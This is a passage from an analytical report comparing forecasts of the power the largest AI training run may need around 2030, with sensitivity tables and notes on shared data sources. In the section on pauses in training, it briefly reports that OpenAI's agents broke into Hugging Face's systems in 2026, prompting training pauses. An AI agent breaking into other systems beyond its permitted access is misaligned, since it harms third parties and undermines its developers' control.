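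Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch had projected, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. If the 2027 figure covers the same four companies, it implies growth of at least 38 percent, which is close to EPRI's rate but from a much higher level.

This makes a slowdown before 2028 unlikely for AI data centers overall, but the largest training run might not grow in proportion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, and that the industry is still not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. A developer that has to turn customers away loses revenue whenever it reserves a large cluster for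 training.

Epoch AI's publications differ on whether growth will slow before 2030. In its analysis of training durations, Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027, when it expects runs to reach their maximum sensible length. But in November 2026, more than a year after its article on lead times, it wrote that the trends in training compute and cost "appear set to continue through 2030".

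### Pauses in training

The forecasts also leave out the possibility that developers deliberately pause training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28, as it describes in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

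In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause that included training with tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether that training has resumed.

A three-month pause has little effect on a forecast for 2030. If the power of the largest run grows 2.6 times a year, a delay of that length lowers it by about a fifth on any given date. Even this effect may be temporary, because construction can continue while developers pause running or training models, and the next training run can use everything built in the meantime.

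A longer pause could do more damage if it reduced revenue or led investors to withdraw. Very large data centers take two to three years to build, so developers have to commit during 2027 to most of the sites they would use in early 2030. If a pause caused them to cancel projects that year, the largest run in 2030 would be smaller even if training had resumed long before.

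## Which assumptions produce the spread

The forecasts of what developers will want run from 4 to 100 GW, before any shortage of power or early slowdown. They have different target dates, and some cover a single training run while others cover a cluster or everything one developer operates:

| Forecast | Headline figure | Target date | What it measures | Baseline | Yearly growth in power | Efficiency growth a year | Duration growth a year |
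|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | 100 GW | August 2030 | Cluster; kind of power not stated | 10 MW in August 2022 | 3.2 times | None | Not stated |
| Epoch AI's supply study, August 2024 | 6 GW | Mid-2030 | Run; power capacity | 27 MW in mid-2024 | 2.4 times | 44%, including 8-bit arithmetic | 20% |
| RAND, early 2025 | 8 GW | "2030" | Run at one location; kind of power not stated | Not in its key findings | 2.8 times from 2028 to 2030 | Not in its key findings | Not in its key findings |
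| Anthropic, March 2025 | 5 GW | "By 2027" | Run on networked clusters; power draw | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | 9 GW | June 2030 | Cluster on one campus; power capacity | 300 MW in March 2025 | 1.9 to 2.0 times | 34% | Not applicable |
| Dean, April 2025 | 10 GW, about 2 GW of it for training runs | December 2027 | One developer's fleet; kind of power not stated | Not stated | 2.5 times in 2027 | 22% | Not stated |
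| Anthropic, July 2025 | 2 GW, then 5 GW | "2027" and "2028" | Data center for one run; power capacity | Not stated | 2.5 times between the two | Not stated | Not stated |
| EPRI, August 2025 | 4 to 16 GW | Start of 2030 | Run; power capacity | 80 MW at the start of 2025 | 2.2 to 2.9 times | 33 to 52% | 10 to 20% |

Comparing the forecasts at the same date reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest from 25 to about 12. In January 2030, Aschenbrenner's path in *Situational Awareness* is at about 50 GW, the cluster trend is at 6.6 GW and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is at about 4 GW. EPRI's range is 4 to 16 GW. RAND's forecast is harder to place because its key findings, as TweakTown quotes them, give only the year. If its 8 GW figure is for December 2030, its growth rate implies 2.8 GW that January.

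How a forecast measures power contributes less to the spread. A run with a power capacity of 9.5 GW has 7.3 to 8.6 GW of IT power. It would draw about 7 GW on average at 76 percent of rated power, the level Newkirk and colleagues found for intensive training.

### Changing one input at a time

EPRI states all its inputs, so its model can show how much each one matters. The power of the largest run in January 2030 is:

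baseline × (compute growth / (efficiency growth × duration growth))⁵

With the middle of each range and a baseline of 80 MW, this gives 9.0 GW. The 9.5 GW quoted for EPRI's central estimate comes from rounding the growth rate up to 2.6. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at their central values:

| Assumption | Value that gives less power | Value that gives more power | Result | Ratio |
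|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 3.6 times a year | 4.9 times a year | 4.2–19.4 GW | 4.7 |
| Target date | January 2030 | End of December 2030 | 9.0–23 GW | 2.6 |
| Efficiency growth | 52% a year | 33% a year | 6.4–12.6 GW | 1.95 |
| Baseline | 80 MW | 150 MW | 9.0–16.9 GW | 1.9 |
| Duration growth | 20% a year | 10% a year | 7.2–11.2 GW | 1.5 |

Compute growth ranks first only because its range is the widest. A 10 percent change in any of the three growth factors changes the result by the same factor of 1.6 over five years, so the ranking depends on how wide a range the forecaster allows for each.

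For compute growth, the choice of data matters even more than the statistical interval. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lowers Epoch AI's growth estimate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year, which would lower the 2030 result to 2.7 GW. Leaving them out but allowing the trend line to jump in 2018 raises the estimate to 4.8 times a year and the result to 17.5 GW. Both approaches are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of 6.5.

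Efficiency would also rank higher if its range were wider. If chips account for as small a share of a site's power as in Epoch AI's later data, efficiency may be improving by only 17 percent a year, and the largest run would need 24 GW. If developers move to 4-bit training and get the full benefit, efficiency could grow by 75 percent a year, and the run would need 3.2 GW. Both cases are less likely than those within EPRI's range.

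Run duration can vary less. EPRI calculates that if it grows 15 percent a year, runs would last 200 days by 2030. Doing the same computation in 100 days would require 18 GW, while doing it in 8.6 months, the longest sensible run in Epoch AI's newer analysis, would require 6.9 GW.

The baseline is the easiest assumption to correct, since it concerns a past quantity that developers could simply publish.

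### Why EPRI's published range is narrower

Setting all three growth rates to the values that give the least power leads to 2.4 GW in January 2030:

80 MW × (3.6 / (1.52 × 1.20))⁵ = 2.4 GW

The opposite choices lead to 34 GW:

80 MW × (4.9 / (1.33 × 1.10))⁵ = 34 GW

The second result is 14 times the first, but the top of EPRI's published range is only four times the bottom because extreme values seldom coincide in the simulation behind it. If each input has a 5 percent chance of falling beyond its low-power limit, all three do so in one trial in 8,000. A single very extreme input can also produce a result below 2.4 GW, but such cases make up less than 1 percent of trials in total.

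EPRI reports the 10th and 90th percentiles, a range that excludes a fifth of the trials. The 5th and 95th percentiles would be roughly 3.8 and 21 GW. The published range mostly reflects uncertainty about compute growth, which accounts for almost 80 percent of the variation between trials. Efficiency accounts for 15 percent and duration for 6 percent.

The simulation varies only growth rates. Varying the baseline between 80 and 150 MW as well would give a range of about 6 to 25 GW. That is higher than the published range but hardly wider in proportion, because uncertainty about five years of growth affects the spread far more than uncertainty about the baseline.

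### From 9.5 GW to 100 GW

The same method shows why Aschenbrenner's figure is more than ten times EPRI's central estimate. His path has the largest cluster at about 160 MW at the start of 2025, twice EPRI's baseline and close to the 150 MW of Grok 3. Replacing EPRI's assumptions with his, one after another, gives:

| Change | Factor | Power after the change |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI's central estimate for January 2030 | – | 9.5 GW |
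| Baseline of 160 MW instead of 80 MW | 2.0 | 19 GW |
| Cluster speed grows 3.2 times a year instead of 3.7 | 0.46 | 8.8 GW |
| Efficiency stays constant instead of growing 42% a year | 5.8 | 51 GW |
| August 2030 instead of January | 2.0 | 100 GW |

The gap between Aschenbrenner's forecast and EPRI's comes from his assumption that every H100-equivalent will keep needing 1 kW, plus seven months of growth. His higher baseline is offset by his slower expected growth in computing speed. With EPRI's efficiency assumption, his path would reach 8.8 GW in January 2030 and 14 GW in August, close to the roughly 17 GW that EPRI's central growth rate gives by August.

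He replies to this objection that developers would use better chips to do more computing with the same power. Power would still grow 3.2-fold a year, but cluster speed would have to grow 4.5-fold, compared with EPRI's 3.7-fold. Faster growth in computing would then explain a factor of 2.7 in the gap, and efficiency would explain none of it.

EPRI's formula can reach 100 GW without Aschenbrenner's assumptions. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW, it gives 63 GW in January 2030 and 100 GW by about May if all three growth rates are set to the values that produce the most power. Compute would have to grow unusually fast, chips improve unusually slowly and training runs barely lengthen, all for more than five years.

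### Does compute or cluster size set the pace?

The forecasts also depend on what developers do when training runs stop getting longer. They could keep compute growing on trend, as in EPRI's main forecast, or keep expanding clusters at the old pace. This assumption matters almost as much as compute growth, but the sensitivity table leaves it out.

At the old pace, cluster speed grows about 2.8 times a year. With EPRI's central rate for efficiency, power then rises by this factor each year:

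2.8 / 1.42 = 1.97

Starting from 80 MW, this assumption gives 2.4 GW in January 2030, compared with 9.0 GW if compute stays on its trend. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW, it gives 4.4 GW. The choice of trend therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 3.8, and EPRI's simulation doesn't include it.

EPRI compares its forecast with the cluster data in an appendix. It estimates that the power of leading clusters grows 1.95 times a year, which it considers roughly consistent with the 2.2 times it measured for training runs. After five years, however, the lower rate gives 2.3 GW and the higher rate 4.1 GW. EPRI considers the cluster data useful because they show directly how fast clusters have grown, without a calculation from compute and duration, but limited because some of the machines served scientific research rather than commercial AI.

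OpenAI's experience in 2025 supports neither trend very well. GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI put the additional money into experiments and other work, which shows that a developer can keep spending more without training a larger model. One developer's choice in one year can't overturn a trend across the industry, though, and xAI set a new record for training compute with Grok 4 at about the same time.

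If power runs short, the available supply would determine the forecast, and efficiency growth would no longer affect it. With only 5 GW available, for example, better chips would let a developer train a larger model but wouldn't reduce the power it uses. EPRI recognizes this possibility, though it took companies' plans for new data centers as some evidence that power was not yet the limit.

### How much of a fleet one run uses

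Comparing forecasts for clusters and fleets with forecasts for a run requires another assumption about what share of the capacity one run uses. Dean's developer gives a fifth of its computing to training runs, while in Epoch AI's 2024 supply study, a single run can use 80 percent. Of a 10 GW fleet, these shares would be 2 GW and 8 GW.

OpenAI is the developer with the most published data. Epoch AI has since revised the split of the company's 2024 computing costs that EPRI took from a press report. The $1 billion for research was only one year's share of costs that OpenAI spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a period of two years and counted $2 billion. It kept training at $3 billion and put inference, or serving users, at $1.8 billion, which makes the split 44 percent training, 29 percent research and 26 percent inference. The split between training and research is uncertain because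 Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separates them. The figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

For 2025, the only available split is between research and development, which includes training, and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two. The company's accounts allow a rough check. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, which is probably largely inference. The first figure covers more than computing, but $10.6 billion of it went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main cloud providers. Comparing that amount with the cost of revenue gives a split of about 59 to 41, not far from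 even.

The split could move back toward training. In early 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of it, or about two thirds, going to training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Anthropic already has a similar split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and paying customers at most 27 percent. The customers' share was low partly because Anthropic had less computing than they wanted.

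None of these figures gives the largest run's share. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small part of R&D spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and unreleased models accounted for the rest.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough estimate of the share of a company's computing capacity that one large training run occupies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, or 6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing that year. But a power forecast depends on the share of capacity the run occupied while it lasted, which was much higher. At 1,500 W per chip, the cluster needed 60 to 150 MW. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, so it had about 0.35 GW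 in the middle of the year. The run therefore occupied between a sixth and two fifths of the fleet, with a central estimate of about a quarter.

The yearly figure is lower mainly because the run lasted only about four months. Applying the 6 percent to a future fleet would underestimate the power of the largest run about fourfold. The 44 percent that OpenAI spent on training would give an overestimate because it covers many runs.

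If one run again takes a quarter of a developer's capacity, a 9.5 GW run in January 2030 requires a fleet of 38 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so its fleet would have to grow by a factor of 2.1 each year. The required factor falls to 1.8 if the run takes half of the fleet and to 1.6 if it takes 80 percent. OpenAI's fleet tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so even growth by a factor of 2.1 would be a considerable slowdown. A 100 GW run at a quarter of capacity would need a fleet of 400 GW, more than the 327 GW that RAND projected for all AI data centers worldwide in 2030.

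EPRI cites a forecast that all training in 2030 could use five times as much compute as the largest run. A 9.5 GW run that lasts 200 days does as much computing as 5.2 GW operating all year. Five times that is 26 GW, about a quarter of the 100 GW that EPRI considers plausible for AI worldwide. So EPRI's central estimate would leave most of the world's AI capacity for experiments and inference.

The share of a single site that one training run uses is less certain, because most of the data cover fleets. xAI appears to have used the entire first stage of Colossus for Grok 3. EPRI points out that companies may build larger sites than any planned run needs to keep their options open. A run using half of the 9 GW cluster in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would need 4.5 GW, close to the bottom of EPRI's range.

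### Shared data and shared authors

The RAND, cluster-trend and EPRI forecasts all fall between 8 and 9.5 GW, but much of their evidence comes from Epoch AI. Joshua You and David Owen of Epoch AI led the work on EPRI's white paper and took the power of past training runs from Epoch AI's database. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Epoch AI as an affiliation for three of its four authors, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim. Its power and cost estimates rely partly on Epoch AI's chip data, and Epoch AI now maintains the paper's dataset.

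Heim and the fourth author, Konstantin Pilz, also worked on RAND's forecast. RAND's worldwide projection assumes that chip production grows 70 percent a year, a rate EPRI traces to Epoch AI's 2024 supply study. EPRI used RAND's estimate of 10.7 GW for early 2025 to support its figure of 10 GW for AI worldwide. It also cited the cluster trend as further evidence that the power used by training runs is growing.

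Several forecasts use Epoch AI's records on AI training, which are the most complete public ones and which few researchers could avoid using. Sharing data doesn't make the forecasts wrong, but an error in the records would shift several of them in the same direction, so their agreement would not reveal it. For example, if Epoch AI has missed the largest runs since Grok 4 because developers no longer publish the details, every forecast that uses its data on models will start too low.

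Company plans are a partly separate source of evidence. EPRI lists planned data centers as independent evidence for its forecast, including sites of 1 GW or more for xAI, Meta and OpenAI. It also lists Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of 5 GW by 2027, but notes that Anthropic gave no concrete plan for such a cluster. That forecast is an opinion about demand and is weaker evidence than a construction project, which shows that a company has committed money.

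Later publications can make the agreement look broader than it is. The 4 to 16 GW forecast on Epoch AI's website is the same as EPRI's. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites RAND's study in its discussion of AI's energy use, but that citation adds no new estimate.

Many of the checks on the forecasts also come from Epoch AI, which estimates the worldwide capacity of AI data centers and tracks the record for power at a single site. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, provides one of the main signs that developers are still expanding quickly. These checks are stronger evidence than agreement between the forecasts because they use newer observations, such as satellite images and financial filings, that forecasters didn't have in 2025. The most independent test would be for developers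 to publish the chip count, power and duration of their largest runs.
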